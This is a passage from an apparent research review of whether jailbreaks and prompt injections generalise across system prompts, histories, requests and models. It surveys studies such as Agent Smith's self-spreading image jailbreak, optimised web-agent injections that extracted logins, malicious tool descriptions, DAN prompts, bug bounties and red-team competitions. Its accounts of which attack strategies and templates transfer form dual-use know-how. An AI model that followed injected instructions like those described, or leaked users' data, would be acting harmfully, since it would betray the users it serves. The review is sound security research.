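*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports the largest comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks on commercial models. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need protection. They tested each of 15 closed models with 2,006 single prompts and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. The table gives the ASRs for some of the models, to the nearest percentage point. The single-turn figures for the two Nova models are calculated from the multi-turn figures and the reported differences.

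| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 64% | 29% |

The single-turn and multi-turn tests rank the models differently. Gemini 3 Pro has a lower ASR than Nova 2 Lite on single prompts but a much higher one over several turns, where Nova 2 Lite has the lowest of the 15 models. The two rates differ by more than 15 points for eight models. Switching on reasoning in Grok roughly halves its multi-turn ASR, and an application's users might never see that setting.

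Conley and Chang show convincingly that a single-turn score is a poor guide to a model's performance against a persistent attacker. Their results are much weaker evidence of how conversation history changes a model's response to a fixed input. The multi-turn attacker adapts its messages to the model's replies, and the report doesn't show that the two sets of attacks match item by item. The Nova results suggest that they differ. An attacker with extra turns can still send one strong prompt at the start, so the fall from 64% to 29% probably reflects different attacks more than the extra turns.

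The margins of error may also be too small, because the report's formula treats every attack as independent even though the multi-turn attacks came from 1,456 conversations, with nearly five attacks in each. For GPT-5.4, the formula gives a margin of about 4 points either way. If attacks in the same conversation always had the same outcome, the margin would be closer to 9. With margins that wide, the largest differences between models would still be clear, but some of the smaller ones would not.

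*MT-JailBench* (2026) addresses some of these problems. It divides multi-turn attacks into modules and fixes the judge and the number of turns, retries and strategies, so that researchers can change one part at a time. This would make attacks easier to compare, though the attacker would still write the conversation history. Conley and Chang also tested the models without a deployer's system prompt, so their results don't show how one would affect the attacks.

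### No full crossing of prompt, history and seed

None of these studies varies the system prompt, an existing history and the random seed in one design. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) comes closest, testing agents in two kinds of scenario with two ways of choosing tokens. In realistic scenarios, GPT-5 refused 77.9% of harmful tasks when the software always took the most likely token, and 76.3% when it sampled. In idealised scenarios, the figures were 91.5% and 90.4%. Refusal rates therefore differed by about 14 points between scenarios and by one or two between ways of choosing tokens. But these rates are averages over many tasks, so whether GPT-5 refused a particular task could have changed much more often from run to run.

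A full design would split the variance of a jailbreak's results into four parts. If the tester combines every sampled system prompt with every sampled history and repeats each combination, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \sigma^2_{s} + \sigma^2_{h} + \sigma^2_{sh} + \mathrm{E}[\,p(1-p)\,]$$

The first two terms measure the separate effects of the system prompt and the history, the third measures their interaction, and the last measures random sampling. The interaction is large when the effect of a system prompt depends on the history that follows it. For example, a rule that blocks a jailbreak at the start of a session might no longer block it after 150,000 tokens of code. Experiments that change only one of the two can't detect this.

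Such a test can be small. Testing a jailbreak with ten system prompts, ten histories and ten repeats of each combination would require 1,000 replies. Gupta and Tanwisuth collected 2.4 million for their study of system prompts. Realistic histories may be harder to obtain, since companies that hold logs of long agent sessions have good reasons to keep them private.

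## Inputs optimised over many contexts, and simulations of interacting agents

When agents talk to one another, they create contexts that nobody designed. Each agent has its own role and remembers its own conversations, so an input passed from agent to agent is processed under a different system prompt and history each time, and the attacker cannot revise it along the way. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, tested whether one image could corrupt up to a million simulated agents in this setting. They call the attack an infectious jailbreak because the attacker plants the image and the agents then spread it among themselves. The models date from 2023, so the results are dated, but the experiment is still probably the fullest test of an input designed to work after any conversation.

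### The "for all histories" conditions

Each simulated agent has a model that reads text and pictures, an album of pictures, a short memory of recent chats, and a retrieval program that searches the album. In every round, software randomly pairs questioners with answerers after splitting the agents at random into the two roles. The questioner writes a plan for choosing a picture, and the retrieval program finds the picture that best matches the plan. The questioner then asks about the picture, and the answerer replies and adds the picture to its own album. Both agents store the exchange in memory. When an album or memory is full, the oldest item drops out.

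Gu and colleagues set three conditions for an ideal image V, which must hold for any pair of agents:

$$\forall P:\quad V \in B^{Q} \;\Rightarrow\; R(P, B^{Q}) = V$$

$$\forall H^{Q}:\quad M([H^{Q}, S^{Q}], V) = Q_{\text{harm}}$$

$$\forall H^{A}:\quad M([H^{A}, S^{A}, Q_{\text{harm}}], V) = A_{\text{harm}}$$

The symbol ∀ means "for all". The first condition is that if V is in the questioner's album B, the retrieval program R picks it for every plan P. The second is that the model M, given V, generates a particular harmful question for every chat history H the questioner may have. The third is that the answerer generates a particular harmful answer for every chat history of its own. S is the instructions given to each agent, including its role.

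The last two conditions require p(x; s, h) to equal 1 for every history, so they are worst-case claims. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that no real image meets them perfectly. Their search instead maximised an average over recorded chats, like the objective described earlier. They did use one worst-case figure to choose the final version of an image, its lowest retrieval score on chats held back from the search. This score matters because the plan that matches the image least is the most likely to retrieve something else.

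### Records from 64 agents, tests on 256 others

Gu and colleagues first ran 64 agents for 32 rounds without any attack, which produced 1,024 chat records. They used 512 of these to make the image and the rest to check it. They then planted the image in a new population of 256 agents with different roles and albums. The roles, such as a snooty mouse or a lazy deer, came from a dataset of characters in the video game *Animal Crossing*.

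The main model was LLaVA-1.5 7B. An agent counted as infected only if it produced the chosen harmful string exactly, and the results are averages over five such strings. Gu and colleagues excluded 28 of 574 strings because they drew harmful replies from the model without an attack.

The test agents had new conversations but used the same model and, apparently, the same instruction templates, so this is one of the easier kinds of held-out test. As the image spread, the agents' histories also came to include the harmful exchanges they had taken part in. These traces of the attack were absent from the original records and could have made the string easier or harder to produce.

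### How far the image spread

One version of the simulation produced short, similar chats. In the other, instructions encouraging agents to play their roles led to longer and more varied chats. The table gives infection rates for an image altered only in a border six pixels wide.

| | Less varied chat | More varied chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ever infected by round 8 | 23.05% | 16.72% |
| Ever infected by round 16 | 93.75% | 88.98% |
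| Ever infected by round 24 | 99.61% | 99.53% |
| Misbehaving in round 16 itself | 90.62% | 81.48% |

In the less varied chats, the share of agents ever infected was the same for all four sizes of image change that Gu and colleagues tested. This suggests that the image worked almost every time in those chats and only the random pairing limited its spread. More varied chats slowed the spread for every size of change, but by how much is uncertain. A second set of results, apparently with the same settings, gives 85.62% instead of 88.98% for the six-pixel border, and the two sets differ by more than five percentage points for another image type.

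Giving the agents longer memories made little difference. Gu and colleagues made the images using histories of three chats, then tested them on agents that remembered up to 15. Across the four image types, the change in the share of agents ever infected by round 16 ranged from a fall of two percentage points to a rise of seven. But fifteen brief chats about pictures are a much smaller change than the long coding session described earlier.

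Images with smaller alterations sometimes failed when chats were more varied. Gu and colleagues examined three failures with a four-pixel border, in which infection rose very slowly, collapsed suddenly or stayed low. Agents kept passing these images on but stopped producing the exact string. Gu and colleagues suggest that new conversations had become too different from those in which the image could work. An image can therefore do well on sampled contexts and then fail as the agents' own activity changes those contexts.

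The largest simulation had about a million agents, and 96.23% of them were misbehaving after 22 rounds. To save computation, Gu and colleagues started it with the image in 1,024 albums, although the paper's opening figure describes a single starting agent. They ran this test with only one harmful string, and 32 rounds took eight high-end processors nearly a month.

### When the spread dies out

Whether the image spreads depends on how quickly agents pass it on and how quickly they lose it. Let c be the share of agents carrying the image, β the chance that a carrying questioner passes it to an answerer without it, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. The number of pairs is half the number of agents, and the chance that a pair combines a carrying questioner with a clean answerer is c(1 − c). In a large population,

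$$c_{t+1} = c_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta c_t(1-c_t) - \gamma c_t$$

An early carrier passes the image to about β/2 new agents per round and keeps it for 1/γ rounds on average, so it creates about β/(2γ) new carriers. If this number is 1 or less (β ≤ 2γ), losses exceed gains for every c above zero and the image dies out. Otherwise, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β, which is 75% when β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1.

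Gu and colleagues use a third quantity, α, for the chance that a carrier misbehaves. If α is 0.95, about 71% of agents in this example are infected in their sense. Because α does not appear in the threshold, a defence that blocks the harmful output but not retrieval would leave the image circulating. The failed images had high β and low α, so they circulated but rarely caused misbehaviour.

Treating rounds as continuous time gives a formula for the number of rounds T needed to reach a given share of carriers from a single one:

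$$T = \frac{2}{\beta - 2\gamma}\,(\ln N + \text{constant})$$

Here N is the number of agents, and the constant depends on β, γ and the target share. With β = 1 and γ = 0, going from a million agents to a billion delays the spread by only 2 ln 1,000, or about 14 rounds. Counting rounds as discrete steps gives about 17, because the number of carriers grows by a factor of at most 1.5 per round and 1.5 to the 17th power is about 1,000.

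Smaller albums raise γ, because pictures drop out sooner. Cutting albums from ten pictures to two lowered the share of agents misbehaving in round 16 from 78.12% to 53.75%. The spread slowed, but current infection still reached 90% at about round 23. Gu and colleagues left open how to build a practical defence that would keep β below the threshold. Their calculation assumes that any two agents are equally likely to meet, whereas many real systems pass messages along fixed routes.

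### What the failed baselines show about hand-tuning

Gu and colleagues compared the optimised image with two hand-written attacks, a picture with instructions written on it and an invented chat record placed in an agent's memory. Neither hand-written attack infected any of the 256 agents, while the optimised image reached nearly all of them.

This contrast does not test the claim about hand-tuning because, according to Gu and colleagues, the baselines could not jailbreak even one agent. The claim concerns inputs that already work in one context, so inputs that never worked provide no evidence about it. In the two-by-two grid from earlier, the experiment covers machine search scored in many contexts but not ordinary hand-tuning.

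The paper shows only one example of each baseline and doesn't describe how much anyone revised them. The idea of writing instructions on a picture came from attacks on GPT-4V, a more capable model from OpenAI. LLaVA-1.5 7B may have been unable to read or follow the instructions, in which case the baseline failed because the model was weak rather than because it was safe.

The scoring rule required an exact match, which also favoured the optimised image, because the search directly raised the probability of the required string while a person could only ask for it in words. An agent that responded to a baseline with something harmful but slightly different counted as uninfected. Gu and colleagues found that some of their own failed images had produced such responses, and argued that exact matching understated the attack's success. A looser rule might have counted some baseline attempts as successes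 too.

The experiment also left out sampling randomness, because the software always chose the most likely token. If the harmful string has 20 tokens and the model gives each a 95% probability, the string will appear every time under this method, but only 36% of the time with ordinary sampling at temperature 1. With sampling, the same image would have a much lower α, and agents would need several encounters before most of them misbehaved.

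A more useful comparison in the paper is between images made from different numbers of chat records. Infection at round 16 generally rose with the number of records, although images made from fewer records could still spread widely. A machine made every image, so this comparison isolates the effect of using more contexts. It supports the claim that scoring over many contexts improves generality, though pixels can change by tiny amounts and are easier to optimise than words.

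### Web pages and user goals

Most of the later evidence concerns text. Web agents are a natural test, because someone who plants text on a page doesn't know what the agent's user will ask for. Johnson, Pham and Le (2025), in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, optimised hidden text against an agent running on Llama 3.1 8B. This is prompt injection rather than jailbreaking in the narrow sense. Many of the target actions, such as clicking a link, were harmless in themselves, so the attack had less safety training to overcome.

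For each of five websites, Johnson and colleagues optimised one string over 25 user goals and tested it on 200 goals. The lowest success rate was 83%. Many of the failed attacks involved goals with one obvious action, such as clicking a named logo. The model probably gave the correct action such a high probability there that the planted string could not outweigh it.

Results were weaker when the page itself changed. Johnson and colleagues optimised another string over eight login pages to make the agent send the user's name and password to an outsider. The agent sent both on seven of those pages, but on only three of 11 new ones. It sent at least one of the two on six of the 11.

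A new page changes much more of the agent's input than a new goal, which changes only a sentence or two. The login test also used only eight pages to make the string, and its target action was more complicated, so the page change may not explain the whole decline. Still, a string that works for 200 goals on one page won't necessarily work on other pages. Johnson and colleagues also made strings for single combinations of page and goal but didn't try them elsewhere, so their study doesn't directly compare the two approaches.

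### Messages that arrive in a different order

Khan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Agents Under Siege*, made that comparison for one kind of change. In their simulated networks of agents, a long message travels in pieces that can reach the target agent in any order, so the attacker needs pieces that work however the system joins them. Khan and colleagues averaged their objective over many possible orders and compared the results with plain prompts and with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the search described earlier.

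One of their three test sets consisted of jailbreak prompts collected from real users. The table gives the success rates on that set, averaged over three randomly generated networks.

| Target model | Plain prompts | Greedy Coordinate Gradient | Averaged over orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.4% | 20.1% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 14.7% | 41.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.5% | 20.3% | 62.7% |
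| Gemma 2 9B | 13.7% | 19.4% | 59.8% |

The ordinary search did only slightly better than the plain prompts, and on Mistral it did slightly worse. Averaging over orders roughly tripled the search's success rate. This is good evidence that the search's objective matters more than whether a person or a machine writes the prompt. But only the order of the pieces was varied systematically, which is a much narrower change than a new role or a long conversation.

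Khan and colleagues also varied how many orders the search sampled at each step. Success was at most 1% with two, four or eight orders, but rose to 8% with 16, 17% with 32 and 56% with 64. The trend fits the argument for scoring many contexts, but 64 was about half of all possible orders, so the search had probably sampled nearly every order by the end. With two or four orders, the search never settled on a solution, so those low rates may reflect failed searches rather than inputs that worked in only a few orders.

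The attack's success also varied with the layout of the network, from about 78% when every agent could contact every other to about 60% when the agents formed a chain. Khan and colleagues cite *Prompt Infection*, a 2024 paper by Lee and Tiwari, as a demonstration that text can copy itself from agent to agent. The failure of the text baseline in *Agent Smith* therefore doesn't mean that text in general can't spread this way.

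### Tool-using agents over many rounds

An agent that uses tools accumulates history as it runs, so an instruction that works early may fail later. *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with malicious tools. The attacker publishes a tool with a misleading description and tries to make the agent call it whenever a particular condition arises.

Zhou and colleagues call an attack ε-persistent if the chance of success is at least ε in every round in which the condition holds:

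$$P(\text{agent calls the tool} \mid C_t) \geq \epsilon \quad \text{for every such round } t$$

This measure takes the worst case over the rounds of a task, where the context C_t is everything in the agent's input at round t. By this measure, a plain hand-written tool description did badly in a 20-round task. It had some success in early rounds and almost none later with the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, and failed from the start with the 7-billion-parameter version.

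When Zhou and colleagues inserted a mention of the condition at the start of the smaller model's reasoning, success rose to about 90% in every round. The history therefore seems to have made the model less likely to connect the planted condition with the tool, rather than more cautious or more likely to refuse.

Their own method first makes a separate string for each of many contexts, then combines these into one string scored across all of them. The combined string did at least as well as the single-context strings in every comparison, and some of the single-context strings failed completely on several tasks. This is the most direct test so far of inputs made for one context against inputs made for many. However, some of the improvement could come from the second stage's other changes, since it also switches to scoring candidates by whether the agent calls the tool and adds more searching.

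The main tests used seven scenarios with 52 combinations of task and round. The table gives the number of successes, calculated from the reported percentages. The two versions of SEAL differ in where the attacker puts the optimised string.

| Attack | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hand-written tool description | 4 of 52 | 38 of 52 |
| Best of five other hand-written attacks | 13 of 52 | 32 of 52 |
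| UDora, an optimised attack designed for one round | 7 of 52 | 23 of 52 |
| SEAL, string in material the agent retrieves | 39 of 52 | 47 of 52 |
| SEAL, string in the tool description | 41 of 52 | 40 of 52 |

On Qwen, the plain hand-written description worked in almost none of the rounds and tasks, and both versions of SEAL did far better than anything written by hand. On Llama, the same description worked across many rounds and tasks. It succeeded nearly three-quarters of the time, only two cases behind one version of SEAL. UDora did worse than the plain description on Llama, even though Zhou and colleagues adapted it to the task and optimised it in the same simulated environment as SEAL.

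These tests again used temperature 0, which leaves out sampling randomness. The main results are also averages over rounds, although persistence is defined by the worst round. In the online maps scenario, one version of SEAL succeeded in only three of nine rounds on Qwen, so its worst round was a complete failure.

### Transfer to other models

An attacker who cannot run a search against the target can optimise the input on an open model and hope it transfers. If it doesn't, it is of little use even if it works across many contexts on the open model.

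Early research suggested that optimised strings would transfer widely. The 2023 paper that introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient reported strings that worked on models they had not been made for, including commercial ones. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested this claim on 13 open models. For each set of source models, they made three strings and measured how much adding them to requests raised the rate of harmful replies.

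Strings optimised on the model combinations recommended in the 2023 paper transferred inconsistently. The average increase was zero on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B, all of which had been safety-trained on preferences between replies. Strings did not transfer reliably even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. Some strings also failed on the model they were optimised for, with an average increase of only four percentage points on Llama 2 13B. Poor transfer was therefore partly due to poor optimisation.

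On models with a simpler kind of safety training, most strings that worked also worked on new harmful requests from five test sets.

Later results on transfer between models are mixed. Johnson and colleagues tried their web-agent strings on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B without success. Khan and colleagues report much better transfer among three small open models. Their prompts made on Llama 2 7B succeeded 74% of the time on that model, 71% on Mistral 7B and 68% on Gemma 2 9B. Prompts that have to work in many orders may depend less on the details of one model, but the studies differ in too many ways to establish this.

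Most recently, Zhou and colleagues found that strings optimised on small Qwen and Llama models also worked on several larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, when the attacker planted them in material the agent retrieved. Strings placed in the tool description transferred less well. Strings optimised on Qwen transferred better to Llama models than Llama strings did to Qwen models, perhaps because Qwen was harder to attack. However, each string works alongside a tool description in plain language, so success on a new model could come largely from the description, which a capable model will understand even if the string has no effect on it.

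*Agent Smith* includes a population in which half the agents ran on LLaVA and half on another model, InstructBLIP, and the image infected nearly all the agents in both halves. Gu and colleagues made the image using both models, so this result doesn't demonstrate transfer.

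## What human attackers have achieved

The hand-written attacks in *Agent Smith* failed on every agent. Elsewhere, people have written jailbreaks that worked on hundreds of questions, on models from several developers, and on agents with different instructions and tools. These successes count heavily against the strong claim, that hand-written jailbreaks cannot generalise, if generalising means working across requests or models. There is much less evidence about generalising across contexts, because most tests of human attackers either kept the context fixed or changed the jailbreak along with it. Whether the successes also count against the weak claim, that hand-tuning gives a person no way to aim for generality, depends on what feedback the attackers had while they worked.

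### Prompts that spread in public

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Users of these platforms had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Most of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once, but 28 kept working on them for more than 100 days.

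Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups of similarly worded prompts. They combined these 55 prompts with 390 forbidden questions and sent every combination to each model five times, so each prompt's success rate on a model is based on 1,950 replies. On GPT-3.5, the average success rate was 69%, and 15 prompts exceeded 95%. Five prompts exceeded 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On four other models of the time, the most effective prompts reached between 91% and 97%.

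GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions with no jailbreak attached, so the jailbreak prompts explain only part of their success rate. It rarely refused questions about political lobbying, for example. Questions about illegal activity are a better test, because GPT-3.5 answered them only 5% of the time without a jailbreak and 99% of the time with the best prompt.

Averages this high also mean that the prompts can have been unreliable on only a small share of questions. If a prompt succeeds 95% of the time overall, at most one question in ten can have a success rate of 50% or lower, because a larger share would pull the average below 95%. The best prompts of 2023 therefore worked across requests and repeated samples, and some also worked across models. But Shen and colleagues ran each model in its default configuration, so their results don't show whether the prompts would have worked with a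 new system prompt or in a long conversation.

The earliest of the five best prompts had been online for more than 240 days, though it may not have worked for that long. Tests on three versions of GPT-3.5 are a better measure of how long prompts last. The 55 prompts had an average success rate of 69% on the March 2023 version, 67% on the June version and 10% on the November version, while questions asked without them stayed at 41% or 42%. The November version refused even to add one and one when the formerly effective prompts were attached. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against the prompts themselves. Small automatic changes to the wording restored much of the success, so the safeguard apparently blocked particular texts more than it fixed the weakness they exploited. A fixed jailbreak that becomes popular can evidently stop working in every context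 at once.

Prompts written by amateurs may have become so general partly because many users tested them. Users discussed in the comments whether a prompt worked. Large families of prompts lasted an average of 208 days and spread to seven sources, compared with 42 days and two sources for small ones. Shen and colleagues suggest that people passed on the prompts that worked and let the others disappear. If so, their choices roughly averaged each prompt's success over many people's questions, samples and perhaps conversations, which no single author could see at the start.

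The evidence for this selection is modest. In a random sample of 129 prompts from the smaller families, the average success rate on GPT-3.5 was 64%, compared with 69% for the large families. The difference was greater among the most effective prompts. Only 12% of the prompts from small families succeeded more than 95% of the time, compared with 27% of those from large families. Most of these users were also probably typing into similar chat windows, so they would have learned little about how a prompt works in other settings, such as a customer-service agent.

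### What testers were paid to find

Organised tests leave clearer records than forums do, but testers look for whatever the organiser rewards. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, meaning a single prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer all ten of its biological and chemical safety questions. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would receive $10,000. The winning prompt had to work from a clean chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI ran a similar bounty for ChatGPT agent, also with ten questions and a clean chat.

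The rules have since changed only in detail. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required one prompt that would get the model to answer five questions, and limited the test to Codex Desktop, an app for the company's coding agent. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme, added GPT-5.6 and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

In these bounties, a "universal" jailbreak is one that works across requests. The context varies little, because a clean chat has no conversation history and a single product largely fixes the system prompt and tools. A prompt could therefore win even if it stopped working after one earlier message, but it would miss the main prize if it worked in every context on only nine of the ten questions. The list of questions does give people who write jailbreaks by hand a score across requests, which ordinary hand-tuning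 lacks.

The bounties also require some reliability under repeated sampling. If the questions are independent and a prompt has a 50% chance on each, it will clear all ten in about one pass in 1,000, and all five in about one in 32. For an even chance of clearing every question in one pass, it needs a success rate per question of 93% with ten questions and 87% with five. Entrants sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's July 2026 announcement mentions no winner, so the public can't tell from the bounties whether anyone can meet this requirement.

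Three other exercises rewarded individual successes. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues had experienced testers at Scale AI attack four specially defended versions of Llama 3 8B. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025, with sponsors including the UK AI Security Institute. For *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants as part of a wider study of defences.

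| Exercise | What counted as success | System prompt and tools | Earlier messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | One harmful answer to one request | One short system prompt throughout | Written by the tester as part of the attack |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Breaking an agent's rules in one scenario | Different in each of 44 scenarios | The tester's own chat, or material the agent read |
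| Nasr and colleagues | Making an agent carry out one unwanted task | Fixed within each challenge | A set task from a simulated user |

None of the three required a successful attack to be universal. The 2025 competition may have encouraged universal attacks indirectly, though, because its $171,800 in prizes rewarded the number and speed of successful attacks. A participant with one reusable template could succeed faster than someone who started over in every scenario. Nasr and colleagues instead gave higher scores to shorter prompts, which rewards trimming an attack to fit one challenge.

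### People against automated searches

The Scale AI testers did far better than the automatic attacks of their time. They succeeded on 52% to 88% of 240 harmful requests, depending on the defence. On the three defences where Li and colleagues ran six automatic attacks themselves, the testers' success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher, even when the automatic attacks got credit for every request on which any of the six worked. Up to three people tried each request for at most 30 minutes each, and successful attempts took 13 to 17 minutes on average.

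The comparison with automatic attacks favoured the human testers. They could choose among three temperatures and talk to the model over many turns, while the automatic attacks had only one turn. Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two sets of figures. More importantly for generality, each conversation had to succeed only once, on the request the tester wrote it for. A jailbreak counted even if it worked by luck, or worked at temperature 0 but would have failed at 1. The testers could clearly find a jailbreak that worked in one context, but neither claim about generality depends on that.

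About a year later, the gap between people and automated attacks looked smaller. Nasr and colleagues compared people with an automatic search on 29 scenarios, each combining a model, a defence and a pair of tasks. In every scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of scenarios with up to 800 queries each. But hundreds of people may have tried a scenario, while the search ran only once on each, without restarting. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two more scenarios than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

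These numbers don't form a proper trend, because the targets, rules and attackers all changed. A plausible reason for the machines' improvement is that the search used Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading model, to read the target's replies and revise the attack, much as a hand-tuner does. The search also worked on one scenario at a time, so both competitors belong in the single-context column of the earlier grid of people and machines. The result therefore shows which is better at tuning for a single context, not whether scoring across contexts helps.

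The competition did vary the context, since participants attacked the same pair of tasks with and without a defence, but the results are hard to use. For a filter called PromptGuard, 9.3% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without the filter and 23.8% with it. A filter that screens out attacks is unlikely to make a model easier to attack, so the difference probably came from differences in who took part and which attacks they submitted. Participants wrote new attacks for each challenge and didn't know whether a defence was present. Resubmitting the successful attacks from each challenge in all the others would have measured context generality directly, with far less work than running the competition took.

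### One template in many agents

The Gray Swan competition comes closer, because the agent in each of its 44 scenarios had its own role, tools and rules. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, of which about 62,000 succeeded. Participants eventually got every model to break the rules in every way the organisers had specified.

With that many attempts, complete coverage doesn't require reliable jailbreaks. If people had spread their attempts evenly, each combination of scenario and model would have received about 1,900. An attack with a success rate of only 0.1% would then have an 84% chance of working at least once on a given combination.

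The more useful evidence comes from attacks that people reused. The organisers converted every successful single-message attack into a vector that represents its meaning, then linked attacks from different scenarios whose vectors were nearly identical. Most attacks were tailored to one goal and one model, but a substantial minority belonged to clusters that had worked on at least five goals and two models with minimal changes. One template, with a slot for the harmful task, succeeded on 58% of the goals with Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33% with Llama 3.3 70B.

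These results bear on the strong claim as it applies to contexts. A person wrote a template that worked under many system prompts and with many sets of tools, and on one model it worked for more than half of the goals. But the harmful task changed along with the agent, so a failure could come from either a harder request or a different system prompt. The clusters also contain only successes, so if someone tried a template in 40 scenarios and it worked in six, the 34 failures would not appear in them. Many of the attacks broke a company's rules for its agent without producing anything that safety training forbids, so they are closer to prompt injections than to jailbreaks.

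The organisers then built a test set from 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one attempt per goal, the attacks succeeded on between 20% and 60% of goals, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the success rate approached 100% for most models. Every attack in the set had worked at least once before, so the failures on a single attempt include attacks that didn't carry over to a new model and attacks that had earlier succeeded by chance.

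Attacks that had beaten the more resistant models carried over best, much as jailbreaks made under a restrictive system prompt did on GPT-3.5 in the experiment by Zou, Chen and Li. These results suggest a crude strategy for hand-tuners, who can work against the most difficult target available and hope that the attacks also succeed on easier ones. This counts somewhat against the weak claim, although the pattern didn't hold for every model in Zou's experiment.

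*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) offers some evidence of how people find broad templates. It reports on a later competition, in which participants hid instructions in material that agents read. The researchers again grouped similar successful attacks and ranked the clusters that worked across models and goals. Four of the top five clusters each came entirely from one participant, and nine people contributed to the fifth. On Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, the number of successes rose sharply when participants discovered templates that transferred widely.

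A few people seem to have noticed that a wording worked in several places and then used it everywhere they could. They could notice this because the competition let them try one text on many agents. They were hand-tuning with results from many contexts, and the earlier grid had no example of that combination. This fits the idea that ordinary hand-tuning is limited because people lack those results, rather than because they lack skill. However, the researchers found the clusters only afterwards, and they warn that shared knowledge of familiar techniques could explain some of the similarity. The competition also had no comparison group of participants who could see only one agent.

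### Old prompts, new requests and new models

In *FORGEDAN*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) directly compared human-written prompts with an automatic search. They tested both on 520 harmful requests and four models, then tried each finished prompt on a request it had not been made for. The ranges below cover the four models.

| | Original request | New request |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written prompts | 4% to 41% | 4% to 41% |
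| FORGEDAN's prompts | 55% to 98% | 54% to 98% |

The success rates of hand-written prompts cover the same range in both columns, as one would expect of fixed prompts that nobody wrote for a particular request. Their rates in the right-hand column are low because the prompts were weak against these models, not because the request changed. The comparison therefore gives no support to the strong claim, even about generalising across requests.

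The weakness of the human-written prompts isn't surprising either. Cheng and colleagues took prompts of the kind Shen and colleagues had collected in 2023 and tested them on newer models such as Qwen 2.5 7B and DeepSeek-V3. No one revised the prompts for these models, whereas the search could try up to ten candidates in each of five rounds against each model. The judge that decided when the search had succeeded followed the same rule as the final scoring, so the search may have benefited from the judge's mistakes. The search also relied partly on human work, because it started from a template and revised it in the style of the human-written prompts.

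The search worked on one request at a time, but its prompts did almost as well on other requests, as a few of Huang and colleagues' suffixes had. All the tests arranged prompt and request in the same plain way, so they don't show whether the prompts would also work across different contexts.

More recent hand-written prompts have also worked across models. In September 2025, an independent researcher spent two or three hours adapting a prompt from an unrelated research tool until it worked reliably on one leading model. It then worked unchanged on two others. In later tests with 179 harmful requests on 23 models, it succeeded on at least 84% of the requests for each of the nine most vulnerable models. It never fully succeeded on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 5. This generality across requests and models, which the researcher had not aimed for at first, contradicts the strong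 claim and is compatible with the weak one.

The same tests ran most of the models with reasoning switched on and off, which is one part of the agent configuration. With reasoning on, the attack success rate fell from 99% to 24% on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but rose from 92% to 99% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. So a template that worked on nearly every request in one configuration could fail on most of them in another, and its author couldn't have predicted this from its success with reasoning off.

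People have little reason to publish a prompt that worked in only one chat window, so published examples like this one show that broad hand-written jailbreaks exist but not how often hand-tuning produces them. Timm and colleagues avoided this problem by testing all 500 of their expert's jailbreaks. Most were universal across requests on one model, but none were universal on either of two others. Broad hand-written jailbreaks have evidently become much harder to find on the best-defended models since 2023, but they remain common on some others.

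### Agents that are hard to search against

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, argue that hand-written attacks have a practical advantage against commercial agents, because an automatic search needs feedback and an outsider may get very little of it. Many searches need the model's gradients or a very large number of calls, and an attack found on another model may not transfer to an agent whose parts are unknown to the attacker.

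Li and colleagues, at Columbia University and the University of Maryland, attacked agents including Anthropic's Computer Use, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. Their attacks were closer to prompt injection than jailbreaking. They wrote every attack by hand, without knowing how the commercial agents worked. In one test, a post on a well-known platform directed the agent to a website they had set up to collect private data. The agent gave up credit card details and addresses in all ten trials, but in none of ten when they sent it straight to the website.

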